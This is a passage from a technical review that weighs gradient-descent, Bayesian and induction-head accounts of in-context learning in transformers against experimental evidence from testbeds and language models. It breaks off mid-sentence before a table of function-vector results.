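The first figure is less impressive than it looks. On SST2, a set of movie-review sentences, prompting was right on 92.7% of all queries and on 91.8% of those that fine-tuning corrected, about what one would expect for an arbitrary subset. On SST5, a harder version with five labels, prompting was right on 66.7% of the queries that fine-tuning corrected but only 45.0% overall, which suggests some overlap. But fine-tuning reached only 73.9% on SST2, barely above the 70.5% that the model achieved without demonstrations. That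 19-point gap between prompting and fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with the idea that prompting and this kind of fine-tuning are the same procedure.

Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, found a flaw in the second measure. Dai and colleagues scaled every attention output to length one before subtracting the output without demonstrations. This leaves part of that original output in both differences and makes them look alike. If prompting and fine-tuning each added an unrelated random change √3 times as long as the original output, the measure would give 0.25, more than the 0.186 in the table. When Deutch and colleagues repeated the comparison without the scaling, the average fell from 0.187 to 0.102. They also changed the third measure to compare changes in attention weights instead of the weights themselves.

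They then applied both corrected measures to an untrained version of the smaller model, which cannot learn from demonstrations. Across the five tasks they report, the similarity of attention outputs averages 0.086 for the trained model and 0.088 for the untrained one. The similarity of attention weights averages 0.22 for the trained model and 0.15 for the untrained one, with the trained model scoring higher on three tasks and slightly lower on two. Their summary that untrained models score comparably is accurate for the first measure but only partly accurate for the second.

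This removes most of the support that the similarity scores gave to implicit fine-tuning, because a score that appears equally in a model without in-context learning has a likelihood ratio of about 1. The attention weights may still provide some evidence, but an advantage on three of five tasks is weak evidence. Deutch and colleagues add that their measures assume a correspondence in every layer, so they could have missed a looser one.

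The direction in which information flows is another reason to doubt that prompting imitates fine-tuning. Fine-tuning adjusts each layer using error signals that travel back through all later layers, but when a model reads a prompt, each layer receives information only from earlier ones. Deutch and colleagues tried a version of gradient descent that trains each layer on its own prediction of the next token. The similarity of attention outputs rose from 0.102 to 0.167 on average, and that of attention weights from 0.267 to 0.336. They suspect that part of the gain comes from irrelevant factors, such as larger updates. The objection doesn't apply to von Oswald and colleagues' construction, because the gradient of a linear model is simple enough for one layer to compute.

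### Weights that could and weights that do

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate two claims. The first is that, for a given task, some set of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent. The second is that the weights produced by ordinary pretraining do this for any well-defined task. Constructions and regression testbeds support only the first claim. Researchers also train a regression testbed on the same kind of task they test it on, which is not true of a language model. Shen and colleagues concede that their second claim may be too strong, and that gradient descent might explain in-context learning on some tasks or with some numbers of demonstrations.

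They first looked for signs of the construction in real weights. If the construction were scaled to the size of LLaMA-7B, an open language model from 2023, with 4,096 numbers each for input and label, more than 99.99% of the entries in the constructed key and query matrices would be zero, as would about 75% of those in the value matrix. LLaMA's own matrices had far fewer entries close to zero.

This comparison rules out less than it seems to. Von Oswald and colleagues had already pointed out that only certain products of the matrices have to match. Rotating the keys and queries together preserves every similarity but can make about half the entries in each matrix nonzero. If the network stores inputs and labels in overlapping directions instead of separate halves of the activation, the matrices can have no zeros at all and still implement the same algorithm.

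A similar reply applies to their observations of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. Its weights continued to shift between 310,000 and 380,000 steps of pretraining, while its few-shot accuracy barely changed. In-context learning therefore does not depend on one exact set of weights, but many sets of weights can carry out the same algorithm.

A better objection is that the projection matrix has to divide by the number of demonstrations, but its weights are fixed and that number varies between prompts. This is a problem for linear attention. Softmax avoids it because the attention weights always add up to one, which makes the division automatic.

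### What order sensitivity excludes

Shen and colleagues' main theoretical argument concerns the order of demonstrations. If in-context learning is equivalent to some training algorithm, a model that reads the demonstrations in its prompt must give the same output for every query as a model that has trained on them. Reordering the demonstrations must therefore change both outputs by the same amount. Ordinary gradient descent averages the gradients of all demonstrations before each step, so their order makes no difference. Language models do respond to order, so they cannot be performing ordinary gradient descent, either on the whole model or on a smaller model inside it.

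They measured the difference in LLaMA-7B on AGNews, which involves sorting news articles by topic. They put eight demonstrations into ten random orders and recorded how much the next-token probabilities varied across the orders. The probabilities varied much more under prompting than after fine-tuning, even when the fine-tuning used SGD or Adam, two common training methods that can depend on order because they update the weights after each small batch of examples. GPT-J and Qwen-7B showed the same pattern. It also held when they trained only the value matrix of one middle or late layer, which was their best guess at where a hidden model might be. They could not search all the other possibilities.

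In further comparisons on four tasks, the ten most probable next tokens differed more between prompting and fine-tuning on the same demonstrations than between two prompts with the demonstrations in different orders. Fine-tuning also made poorer use of small samples. Its accuracy on AGNews was 42% with eight examples and 69% with 512, and only the latter was comparable to prompting with a few examples. With a single demonstration, one version of fine-tuning did roughly match the accuracy of prompting on each task, but that version varied by task.

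The theorem is correct, but it excludes fewer kinds of gradient descent than the name suggests. Swapping the two demonstrations of the correlated prompt makes this visible. With a learning rate of 0.8, the predictions are:

| Method | Original order | Swapped order |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step on both demonstrations | −0.64 | −0.64 |
| Two gradient steps on both demonstrations | −1.38 | −1.38 |
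| Posterior mean, λ = 0.25 | −1.63 | −1.63 |
| One step per demonstration, in sequence | −1.25 | −0.64 |
| Two attention layers that only look backward | −1.38 | −0.77 |

The argument rules out the first three methods as exact descriptions of a language model. One of them is the posterior mean, so order sensitivity gives no reason to prefer this kind of Bayesian inference to gradient descent. The martingale test in the next section uses a related property to challenge Bayesian accounts.

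The fourth method remains possible because each step starts from the weights produced by the previous one, so order can affect the result. Deutch and colleagues point this out, and Dai and colleagues had used this method for their comparison. Shen and colleagues did measure updates on one demonstration at a time, but they made up to 200 passes through the data and measured every 20 passes. Sensitivity to order fell as training went on, so their results provide little evidence about a single pass, when order should matter most.

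The last row uses von Oswald and colleagues' construction but lets attention reach only backward, as it does in most language models. The first layer therefore corrects each demonstration's label using only that demonstration and earlier ones. In the original order, (0.6, 0.8) comes second and its correction uses both demonstrations, but in the swapped order it comes first and its correction leaves out the other one. The second layer then works with a different remaining error, even though the weights are the same. With a single layer, the order doesn't matter, because the query comes last and can attend to both demonstrations.

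Early layers may also mix information from earlier demonstrations into later ones before any gradient step, in which case even a step that treats all demonstrations alike will depend on their order. The theorem requires exact equality, so gradient descent on all demonstrations at once could still be a fair approximation where order has only a small effect, as in the newer models that Li and colleagues tested.

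The experiments provide stronger evidence against ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model than against gradient descent on a small internal model. The latter remains possible, but the evidence for it comes from networks trained on regression.

### Context as a change of weights

A different argument for implicit training avoids the question of order, because it applies to any prompt. It rests on the equivalence that Dherin and colleagues proved between a prompt and a change of weights, which is easy to see with single numbers. Suppose a weight of 3 multiplies an activation, and the prompt raises that activation from 2 to 4. The result is 12. Without the prompt, a weight of 6 gives 12 as well. In general, if the attention layer outputs a without the context and a′ with it, and the next layer has weights W, the smallest change that reproduces the effect is

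ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / |a|²

The formula holds as long as *a* is not zero. It doesn't require trained weights, and Dherin and colleagues state that it holds for a network at initialization. It also doesn't require a prompt with demonstrations, or even attention, which can be replaced by a recurrent layer that reads a sequence step by step.

*Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn et al., 2025) extended the result to the designs used in Gemma, Llama, Mistral and other recent models. The main conditions are that a change of weights can restore the input to the block's internal computation and can then correct the block's output. In one test, Gemma 3 was prompted to write a weather forecast for Mars in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot. With altered weights and no prompt, the model gave almost the same probabilities for each next token as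 it had with the prompt. The weight changes had to be recomputed for every token from the activations of a run with the prompt, and infinitely many other changes would have given the same output.

The equivalence held even for the Mars prompt, which contains no demonstrations and so gives the model no task to learn from examples. It would also hold for a transformer that used induction heads, performed Bayesian inference, or had random weights. Because it holds in all of these cases, it has a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot identify a mechanism. It may still be useful for other purposes, such as replacing a long prompt with a fixed change of weights, which Dherin and colleagues did approximately in a small regression model.

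More specific versions of the claim can be informative because they can turn out to be false. Dherin and colleagues show that when attention is linear, the demonstrations are input-label pairs and the weights take particular values, the implicit change amounts to one gradient step on the squared error of all the demonstrations. Von Oswald and colleagues had found essentially this case in trained layers. For a softmax transformer trained on regression, Dherin and colleagues compared the implicit changes with those made by fine-tuning on the same demonstrations. The two reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions. Given Deutch and colleagues' results, the natural control would be to repeat the comparison in an untrained network.

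Dherin and colleagues also replaced the attention layer with a recurrent one of similar size. With attention, each new demonstration changed the implicit weights less than the one before, and the changes approached zero. With the recurrent layer, the changes stayed erratic, which may help explain why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. The equivalence between context and weights holds exactly in both networks, so no one could have predicted this difference from it.

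## Bayesian inference: from hidden Markov models to language models

The Bayesian account of in-context learning has its own testbed, with data that look more like text than regression problems do. In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) started from the fact that documents stay consistent over long stretches. A short biography, for example, tends to move from name to nationality to occupation, so a network that recognizes this pattern can better predict the next word. They argued that the same ability explains few-shot prompting. The lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" are evidence that a text follows the biography pattern, and a model that infers this will complete "Marie Curie was" with "Polish".

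### Five hidden Markov models

Xie and colleagues generated artificial documents with hidden Markov models (HMMs). An HMM moves randomly among unobserved states, and each state emits tokens with its own probabilities. Xie and colleagues call a set of probabilities for moving between states a concept. Their dataset, GINC, has 1,000 documents totaling about 10 million tokens, and each document follows one of five equally likely concepts. A prompt joins up to 64 demonstrations that share a concept, separated by a special token.

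A predictor that knew the five concepts, but not which one a prompt follows, would average over them:

p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

This is the posterior predictive again, with concepts in place of regression weights. Suppose each demonstration is twice as probable under the right concept as under any of the other four. The right concept's probability then rises from 0.2 to 8/12 ≈ 0.67 after three demonstrations and 1,024/1,028 ≈ 0.996 after ten. By then, the weighted average of the concepts' predictions is almost the same as the right concept's prediction. The network has only selected a task it learned in training, though it seems to have learned a new one.

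Prompts differ from documents, which complicates the argument. A biography rarely jumps from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", as a prompt can between demonstrations. If each such jump were three times as probable under a wrong concept as under the right one, it would outweigh the two-to-one evidence within each demonstration, and adding demonstrations would make the prediction worse. Xie and colleagues prove that the prediction approaches the best possible one as demonstrations are added if the evidence within a demonstration exceeds the distortion at its boundaries. Longer demonstrations should also help because they contain more evidence per boundary.

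As the theory predicts, transformers trained on GINC were more accurate when demonstrations were more numerous or longer. They also reproduced several observations from GPT-3. Larger networks were more accurate. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens, accuracy rose from 60.2% with 4 layers to 81.2% with 12 and 84.7% with 16, although the 12-layer and 16-layer networks predicted ordinary documents equally well. Reordering the same four demonstrations changed the 4-layer network's accuracy by 10 to 40 points. In a variant with 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, a few demonstrations gave lower accuracy than none. In-context learning failed when the training data had only one concept or random transitions, and when prompts followed concepts absent from training.

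LSTMs trained on the same data did even better than transformers. With the 50-token vocabulary, an LSTM with 28 million parameters reached 95.8%, compared with 84.7% for a transformer with 115 million. With 150 tokens, the gap was only about one point. Xie and colleagues suggest that LSTMs may benefit from their similarity to HMMs, since both carry a state forward from token to token.

LSTMs have no attention heads, so accuracy can rise with more and longer demonstrations in a network without induction heads. The rise in accuracy on GINC is therefore very weak evidence that a network contains them, although the transformers may still have had induction heads and an LSTM may be able to copy by other means. Xie and colleagues report the effect of demonstration order only for the 4-layer transformer, so this comparison doesn't cover it.

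The testbed also permits other descriptions of what the network does. *Understanding Emergent In-Context Learning from a Kernel Regression Perspective* (2023) uses the same kind of HMM mixture but describes in-context learning as kernel regression, which combines labels by similarity. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that a transformer trained on GINC can form a task vector, an internal vector encoding the task the prompt demonstrates, when training includes an extra loss for this purpose. The internal structure may therefore depend on the training objective as well as the data.

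A blog post from the Stanford AI Lab extended the Bayesian framework to GPT-3, drawing on Min and colleagues' experiments with random labels. If the inputs and the format are enough to identify a familiar task, wrong labels should lower accuracy only a little. The accuracy results fit this explanation, but they would also fit any other mechanism that relies mainly on the inputs and the format.

### The martingale property

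A more demanding test checks the martingale property, which *Martingale Score* (2025) defines as the requirement that the expected posterior equal the prior. For example, someone who expects to be more confident tomorrow, whatever the evidence shows, should already be more confident today. The test can be run without knowing the model's prior or having access to its activations.

Suppose a coin has landed heads three times in four flips, and that every bias was equally likely at the start. The posterior predictive for heads is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2) = 2/3. Now let the predictor invent the next flip using its own probabilities and treat it as data. After an invented head, which has probability 2/3, its prediction rises to 5/7. After an invented tail, it falls to 4/7. The average is

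2/3 × 5/7 + 1/3 × 4/7 = 14/21 = 2/3

so the invented flip changes nothing on average. A predictor that moved to 0.8 after heads and 0.6 after tails would average 0.73, which means that it gained confidence from data it had made up.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, turned this property into a test of language models. Formally, for every k,

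p(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = p(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

where Z₁, …, Zₙ are the observations so far. The equation must hold for any predictor that treats the data as exchangeable, meaning that it gives a sequence the same probability in every order, because such a predictor can swap the next observation with any later one. Their example is a drug trial in which a language model has seen 50 of 100 patients and fills in the rest. Its average forecast should be the same for patient 51 as for patient 100, since the order of the patients carries no information.

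Falck and colleagues gave a language model a series of observations and had it generate many continuations. They then checked whether the average value shifted along a continuation, and whether each value was as closely related to distant later values as to the next one. They sampled a reference Bayesian model in the same way to find the range of results to expect by chance. One experiment used random zeros and ones, with the probability of a one set to 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. Another used numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of −1, 0 or 1. The third described patients in words, with a disease affecting 70% of those who had a symptom and 30% of those who did not. They tested Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4.

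With 50 observed zeros and ones, continuations of 25 values mostly stayed within the reference range, with GPT-4 the main exception. Continuations of 100 values left the range more often. In the bell-curve experiment, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed with 100 observations and continuations of only 50, and GPT-3.5 deviated from the reference in other settings. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed the clinical experiment with 80 observations and continuations of 40. Agreement with the reference on short continuations was therefore largely limited to the experiment with zeros and ones.

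Failures on short continuations are stronger evidence against Bayesian inference than drift over long ones, which could come from occasional errors in an otherwise Bayesian procedure. As Falck and colleagues point out, a model that usually follows Bayesian rules but has a small chance p of deviating at each step will deviate somewhere in a continuation of m values with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ. If p is 1%, that probability is 22% for 25 values and 63% for 100.

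They also examined how quickly the models became more certain. Under Bayesian inference, the spread of estimates across continuations should shrink at a known rate as observations accumulate. It shrank too slowly for Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5, but came closer to the Bayesian rate for the larger GPT-3 and Mistral-7B, which had also followed the martingale property best on zeros and ones.

### What passing and failing establish

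Failing the test rules out exact Bayesian inference on exchangeable data, because every such procedure has the property, but other procedures have it too, so passing does not establish Bayesian inference. For example, a predictor that moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new outcome passes. Its estimate goes from 2/3 to 0.7 after heads or 0.6 after tails, and the average, weighted by the predictor's own probabilities for heads and tails, is again 2/3. This is gradient descent with one step per observation and a learning rate of 0.1. It is not Bayesian inference about a coin with a fixed bias, because it gives recent flips more weight than early ones. A predictor that uses the raw frequency of heads also passes. After three heads in four flips, its estimate goes from 3/4 to 4/5 or 3/5, and the weighted average is again 3/4.

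Failing the martingale test also does not show that a model is "not Bayesian." Suppose a forecaster knows that each day, rainy or dry, has a 0.9 probability of having the same weather as the day before. After a rainy day, the probability of rain is 0.9 for the next day and 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82 for the day after. These forecasts follow the rules of probability exactly but violate the martingale property, because the order of the days matters. The ideal predictor for GINC can violate it for the same reason, since the hidden state at the end of one demonstration affects what is likely to come next. A language model might also violate it by assigning some probability to a pattern in a sequence that the experimenter knows to be random.

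Falck and colleagues limit their conclusion to exchangeable data, and within that limit it is sound. Their results are evidence against the idea that these models treat demonstrations as independent samples from one unknown distribution. They do not rule out Bayesian inference with a prior under which the order of the demonstrations matters. That account needs independent evidence about the prior, however, because almost any set of predictions will fit if researchers can choose the prior after seeing the results.

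### Approximate Bayesian accounts

Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exact Bayesian predictors and ask how much the deviations cost. They measure the cost with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here is the average number of extra bits needed to encode the next observation using the model's probabilities in place of the Bayesian ones. For data whose order carries no information, they split it into two parts:

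average cost of one ordering = cost of the order-averaged prediction + cost of not averaging

Suppose the Bayesian prediction is 0.5 and a model predicts 0.6 with the demonstrations in one order and 0.4 in the other. The average of the two equals the Bayesian prediction, so it adds no expected log loss, while using a single ordering adds 0.029 bits.

In tests with 256 observations, Qwen2.5-7B's loss per prediction was higher than the Bayesian rule's by 0.020 bits for two symbols and 0.039 bits for four. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the differences were 0.011 and 0.022 bits. Chlon and colleagues calculated these figures after mixing 1% of uniform probability into the models' predictions. On regression prompts with one input variable, Qwen2.5-7B's excess loss fell from 0.388 bits with 25 observations to 0.131 with 100.

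These are good predictions, but a small loss can still allow noticeable effects of order. In the example above, 0.029 bits corresponds to a swing of 20 percentage points. Sequences this long also do little to distinguish Bayesian inference from copying, as with the Markov chains discussed earlier.

The short sequences are more informative. After one observation, the language model's order-averaged prediction gave up to 0.68 of its probability to symbols that had not yet appeared, whereas raw-frequency copying would give them none. The prediction was closer to the Bayesian one than to the raw frequency, especially when there were few observations. This is evidence against pure copying, but it doesn't identify the circuit. D'Angelo and colleagues showed that an induction head that also attends to a start marker can produce exactly the same smoothing.

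Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *From Drift to Coherence*, applied the martingale test to multiple-choice questions, where they could read the probability of each option directly. They had Llama-3.1-8B answer the same commonsense question repeatedly, keeping its earlier answers in the prompt. Its average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the prompt with five answers sampled separately from the model removed most of the drift.

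Kim and colleagues acknowledge that settling is necessary but not sufficient for the martingale property. They suggest that the earlier answers give the model information about its own uncertainty. A simpler possibility is that the model starts copying the frequencies of those answers, which would also keep its average prediction stable. The prompts contain no solved examples of a task, so the result is only indirect evidence about in-context learning.

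Other researchers use the Bayesian account as a working assumption and try to enforce it. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) relies on Bayesian behavior to estimate uncertainty but notes that this behavior is only approximate in long generations. The method therefore encourages predictions that do not depend on order and filters out generated data that violate the assumption. These steps may well improve the estimates, but they provide no independent evidence that the original model was Bayesian.

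On balance, these replies support the claim that some language models come close to Bayesian predictions on simple sequences. This claim is about the function a model computes, and deviations from Bayesian predictions can help identify the algorithm that computes it. If a model's predictions depend on the order of the demonstrations, an account of its mechanism has to explain why, even if the dependence raises the loss by only a few hundredths of a bit.

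### Exact posteriors in a wind tunnel

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) built testbeds, which they call Bayesian wind tunnels, where they could calculate the exact Bayesian answer at every position. In one task, a secret code pairs each of 20 inputs with a different output. After the prompt has revealed 16 pairs, four outputs remain, and an ideal predictor gives each of them probability 1/4 for a new input. A network cannot memorize the roughly 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible codes.

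Another task uses a new HMM, with five states and five symbols, for each sequence. The prompt begins with a header that encodes the HMM's probabilities, and the network must track the hidden state. In GINC, by contrast, the network learns five fixed concepts in training and must work out which one applies. A recall task tests whether a network can retrieve a cue's partner from a list of pairs. A regression task resembles those in the earlier sections.

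The main measure is the gap in entropy, the uncertainty of a prediction in bits, between the network and the exact answer. Agarwal and colleagues compared transformers with LSTMs, MLPs and Mamba, a network that replaces attention with a running state whose updates depend on the input:

| Network | Error on codes (bits) | Error on HMMs (bits) | Recall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.007 | 0.049 | 100% |
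| Mamba | 0.010 | 0.024 | 97.8% |
| LSTM | 0.009 | 0.411 | 0.5% |
| MLP | 1.85 | 0.40 | chance |

A transformer tuned for the HMM task did much better, with an error of 0.000075 bits on sequences of the training length and 0.029 bits on sequences two and a half times as long. Since different predictions can have the same entropy, Agarwal and colleagues also compared the full probability distributions. The KL divergence from the exact posterior was about 0.001 bits for codes and 0.0002 bits for HMMs.

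The MLPs had almost the same number of parameters as the transformers and received the whole context, but they failed on both main tasks. On regression, their divergence from the exact answer was about six times that of the transformer. Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs came close to the best possible error on a similar task when given enough training, so at least part of the failure may be due to the training procedure. The LSTMs failed here, where they had to apply a new set of HMM probabilities in every sequence, but LSTMs outperformed transformers on GINC, so their result is also specific to the task.

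Mamba matters most for the question of shared mechanisms because it has no attention heads, yet it tracked the hidden states at least as accurately as the transformer in the same comparison. Its final-layer activations formed five clusters, one for each hidden state, and it made its predictions by updating a running state instead of matching queries to keys. Therefore, even a near-exact match to the Bayesian answer, which is about as demanding as a behavioral test can be, is not enough to identify the circuit that produced it.

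Agarwal and colleagues describe three stages inside the transformer. In the first layer, the keys, which are the vectors that attention compares with a query, are nearly perpendicular for different inputs, giving each hypothesis a separate slot. In later layers, queries increasingly align with the hypotheses that the evidence has not eliminated. Finally, the attention outputs lie along a smooth curve ordered by the entropy of the exact posterior, so an output's position on the curve encodes how uncertain the prediction should be.

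The evidence for perpendicular keys is weaker than the evidence for the curve. In the code task's 192-dimensional network, the keys have an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.052, where zero means perpendicular. Agarwal and colleagues give 0.082 for random vectors, but the usual approximation for random vectors in d dimensions, √(2/(πd)), gives 0.058. In the 256-dimensional HMM network, the trained keys average 0.061 and the approximation gives 0.050. By this standard, the keys are only slightly more perpendicular than chance in the code network and no more perpendicular than chance in the HMM network.

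Ablation shows that the networks need several of these parts. Removing any layer of the code network raised its error more than tenfold, and one head in the first layer mattered far more than any other. A network with no attention in its top two layers had an error of 0.0016 bits at the training length but 1.79 bits on the longest sequences. These interventions removed heads and layers but did not test whether the network reads its uncertainty from the curve.

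### The limits of a near-exact match

Consistently renaming all the symbols in a problem gives an equivalent answer under Bayes' rule. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (Dalal, Misra and Parekh, 2026) used this fact to test whether a transformer could infer which kind of rule had produced its demonstrations. Each rule on the numbers 0 to 15 was either a rotation, which adds a fixed amount and wraps around, or an arbitrary one-to-one code. If the two kinds are equally likely beforehand, three demonstrations consistent with a rotation raise the probability of a rotation to 0.995, because an arbitrary code would rarely produce them.

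With ordinary number tokens, the transformer's entropy error was 0.12 bits. When Dalal and colleagues renamed the symbols at random in every sequence and supplied a header showing their order, the error rose to 1.28 bits and the network failed to infer the kind of rule. Increasing its size from 2.8 million to 316 million parameters did not help. The network succeeded when the new names stayed fixed throughout training, with an error of 0.009 bits. It also succeeded with changing names when the rules required no arithmetic, such as codes that return every symbol to itself when applied twice.

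The close match on number tokens therefore came from a procedure that depended on each token keeping the same meaning. Dalal and colleagues trained a separate network for each condition, so the result is about what transformers learn under a given training setup. Still, a network that had learned to apply Bayes' rule to any set of symbols would not have failed when the names changed.

Dalal and colleagues also gave the tasks to leading language models, which moved toward the right kind of rule as evidence accumulated. Their errors were about 55 times those of the purpose-trained network. This ratio is rough because the researchers could see only the five most probable tokens from some models and had few samples from others.

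### The same geometry in language models

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra looked for the wind-tunnel geometry in pretrained models in a companion study, *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs* (2025). They measured how much of the variation in final-layer value vectors, the information that attention passes on, lies along the two main directions. They also measured how much attention narrows from the first layer to the last. A final test used prompts with up to eight words labeled positive or negative and compared a model's position along its main direction with the entropy of a calculated Bayesian posterior. The results for six of the models were:

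| Model | Variation in two directions, mixed topics | Variation in two directions, mathematics | Narrowing of attention | Correlation with Bayesian entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 99.7% | 99.9% | 82% | about 0.70 |
| Phi-2 | 60.6% | 63.5% | 86% | about 0.80 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 51.4% | 73.6% | 31% | about 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.1% | 48.1% | 65% | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 15–20% | about 80% | 20–30% | not reported |
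| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 14.1% | 39.1% | 5% | 0.03 |

The concentration of value vectors in a few directions persisted most widely, and in most of the models it increased when all the prompts were about mathematics. The narrowing of attention varied far more. It was strongest in Phi-2 and Pythia-410M, which have separate keys and values for every attention head, and nearly absent in DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which compresses keys and values into a small shared vector. DeepSeek-V2-Lite's main direction was also unrelated to the Bayesian entropy, so low-dimensional geometry can exist without tracking the evidence in a prompt.

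Some of the study's results warrant caution. It reports the main direction's share in Pythia-410M as 79.6% in its detailed comparison, but as 12 to 25% elsewhere for mixed topics. Whether the keys count as perpendicular depends on the baseline. Their similarities after training, 0.034 to 0.18, are lower than the 0.35 to 0.45 reported for untrained weights, but most are higher than the 0.02 to 0.04 reported for random vectors of the same length.

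One control for the labeled-word test is also hard to interpret. Shuffling the labels within a prompt largely stopped the movement along the main direction, which Agarwal and colleagues take as a sign that the movement reflects evidence. But the posterior they define depends only on how many labels of each kind the prompt contains. Shuffling doesn't change those counts, so if the main direction tracked this posterior, the movement along it should have continued as before.

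To find out whether a model uses the geometry, Agarwal and colleagues removed the direction associated with entropy from the value vectors of Pythia-410M. If u is a vector of length one along that direction, each value vector v becomes

v − (v·u)u

which deletes the component along u and leaves the rest alone. They did this at five of the model's 24 layers at once. The correlation between the direction and the model's entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.07, so the intervention did disrupt the geometry. But the model's agreement with the Bayesian posterior on the labeled-word prompts changed by less than 1%. Removing random directions left the correlation in place and slightly improved the agreement.

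The study describes the geometry in some passages as used during inference and in others as a "representational trace", or by-product of the computation. The intervention supports only the second description, because it shows that Pythia-410M contains information about uncertainty but not that the model relies on this direction. The model may hold the same information in other directions or in layers the intervention didn't change, so a more distributed Bayesian computation isn't ruled out. But finding wind-tunnel geometry in a language model isn't enough to conclude that it makes predictions the way the wind-tunnel models do.

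## Induction heads and function vectors in language models

Researchers found induction heads and function vectors by analyzing the internals of networks trained on ordinary text. Gradient descent and Bayesian inference, by contrast, were first proposed as theories of what a network might compute, and researchers later looked for them in language models. Induction heads and function vectors are specific enough that researchers can check whether a testbed has them, but they are a useful standard only if the language model's few-shot behavior depends on them.

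### How an induction head works

An induction head relies on a second attention head, in an earlier layer, to find the token it copies. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, illustrate this with the opening of a Harry Potter novel, which mentions "Mrs Dursley" more than once. When the model reaches another "Mrs", the circuit works as follows:

1. In an early layer, a separate attention head has copied information about each token to the position after it. The position of "Dursley" therefore holds a record that "Mrs" came before it.
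2. In a later layer, the induction head at the new "Mrs" looks for positions with such a record, and gives "Dursley" most of its attention. This step is called prefix matching.
3. The head copies what it found, which raises the probability of "Dursley".

The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including random ones, but it can also make predictions worse. As it formed during training, models became worse at predicting "Potter" in the passage's first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

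Answering a few-shot prompt usually takes more than literal copying. In "hot → cold, big →", "cold" followed the first arrow, so a strict induction head would predict "cold" after the second. Olsson and colleagues hypothesized that large models contain a fuzzy version of the circuit, which matches tokens that are merely similar and predicts a continuation similar to the earlier one.

To find induction heads, Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, give a model 50 random tokens, r₁ to r₅₀, followed by the same 50 again. At the second occurrence of rᵢ, written r′ᵢ, an induction head should attend to the token that came after the first occurrence. The induction score adds up this attention:

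S = Σ attention(r′ᵢ → rᵢ₊₁), for i = 1 to 50

Yin and Steinhardt rescale the total to between 0 and 1 and average it over 1,000 random sequences. A head that attended equally to every token so far would score about 0.014. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) used a similar score on Llama-3-8B, an open model with 1,024 heads. About 3% of the heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98.

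This score is a behavioral signature too, but of a single head instead of a whole model. It measures where the head attends, not how the network produced that attention or what the head does with the information. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that identifying a true induction head requires analyzing the circuit. Different mechanisms can also produce the same attention pattern. Olsson and colleagues changed some transformers so that each head could blend a token's key with the previous token's key. These transformers don't need the separate copying head in step 1, so even a single layer can express an induction head.

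### The case for induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large transformers. They measured in-context learning mainly by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th (the token-loss difference), rather than by few-shot accuracy. They chose this measure because it doesn't depend on a particular set of tasks.

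They followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training. (A nat is a unit of prediction loss equal to 1.44 bits.) Induction heads formed in the same period. Ordinary one-layer models, which cannot build the circuit, showed neither change. One-layer models with the blended keys developed a larger token-loss difference, as the hypothesis predicts.

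Olsson and colleagues call their evidence strong and causal for small models made only of attention layers, where removing the induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. For small models that also had MLP layers, which process each position separately, they report strong causal evidence that induction heads contribute to the difference, but weaker evidence that the heads account for most of it. For large models, they had no ablations and relied mainly on correlations. They warn that the abrupt change might be the moment when a model learns to combine its layers, which would make induction heads and other mechanisms possible at the same time. They also note that the mechanism could change later in training even if the token-loss difference stays constant.

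### Vectors that trigger a task

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) investigated which attention heads carry information about a few-shot task to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. Their tasks included giving a word's antonym and a country's capital.

They first recorded each head's average output at the last token over many prompts for one task. Then they shuffled the labels in those prompts, so that the demonstrations no longer showed the task. While the model read a shuffled prompt, they replaced one head's output with its average from the intact prompts and measured how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. Yin and Steinhardt call this the function vector score, or FV score:

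FV score = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt, y is the correct answer, and f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model assigns to y. The notation a := ā means replacing the head's output a with its average ā. If the replacement raises the probability of "small" from 0.10 to 0.16, the head's score on that prompt is 0.06.

In GPT-J, Todd and colleagues chose the ten heads with the highest average scores out of 448. The sum of those heads' average outputs for a task is that task's function vector. They added the vector to the activation of the last token, about a third of the way through the network. Average accuracy on six tasks changed as follows:

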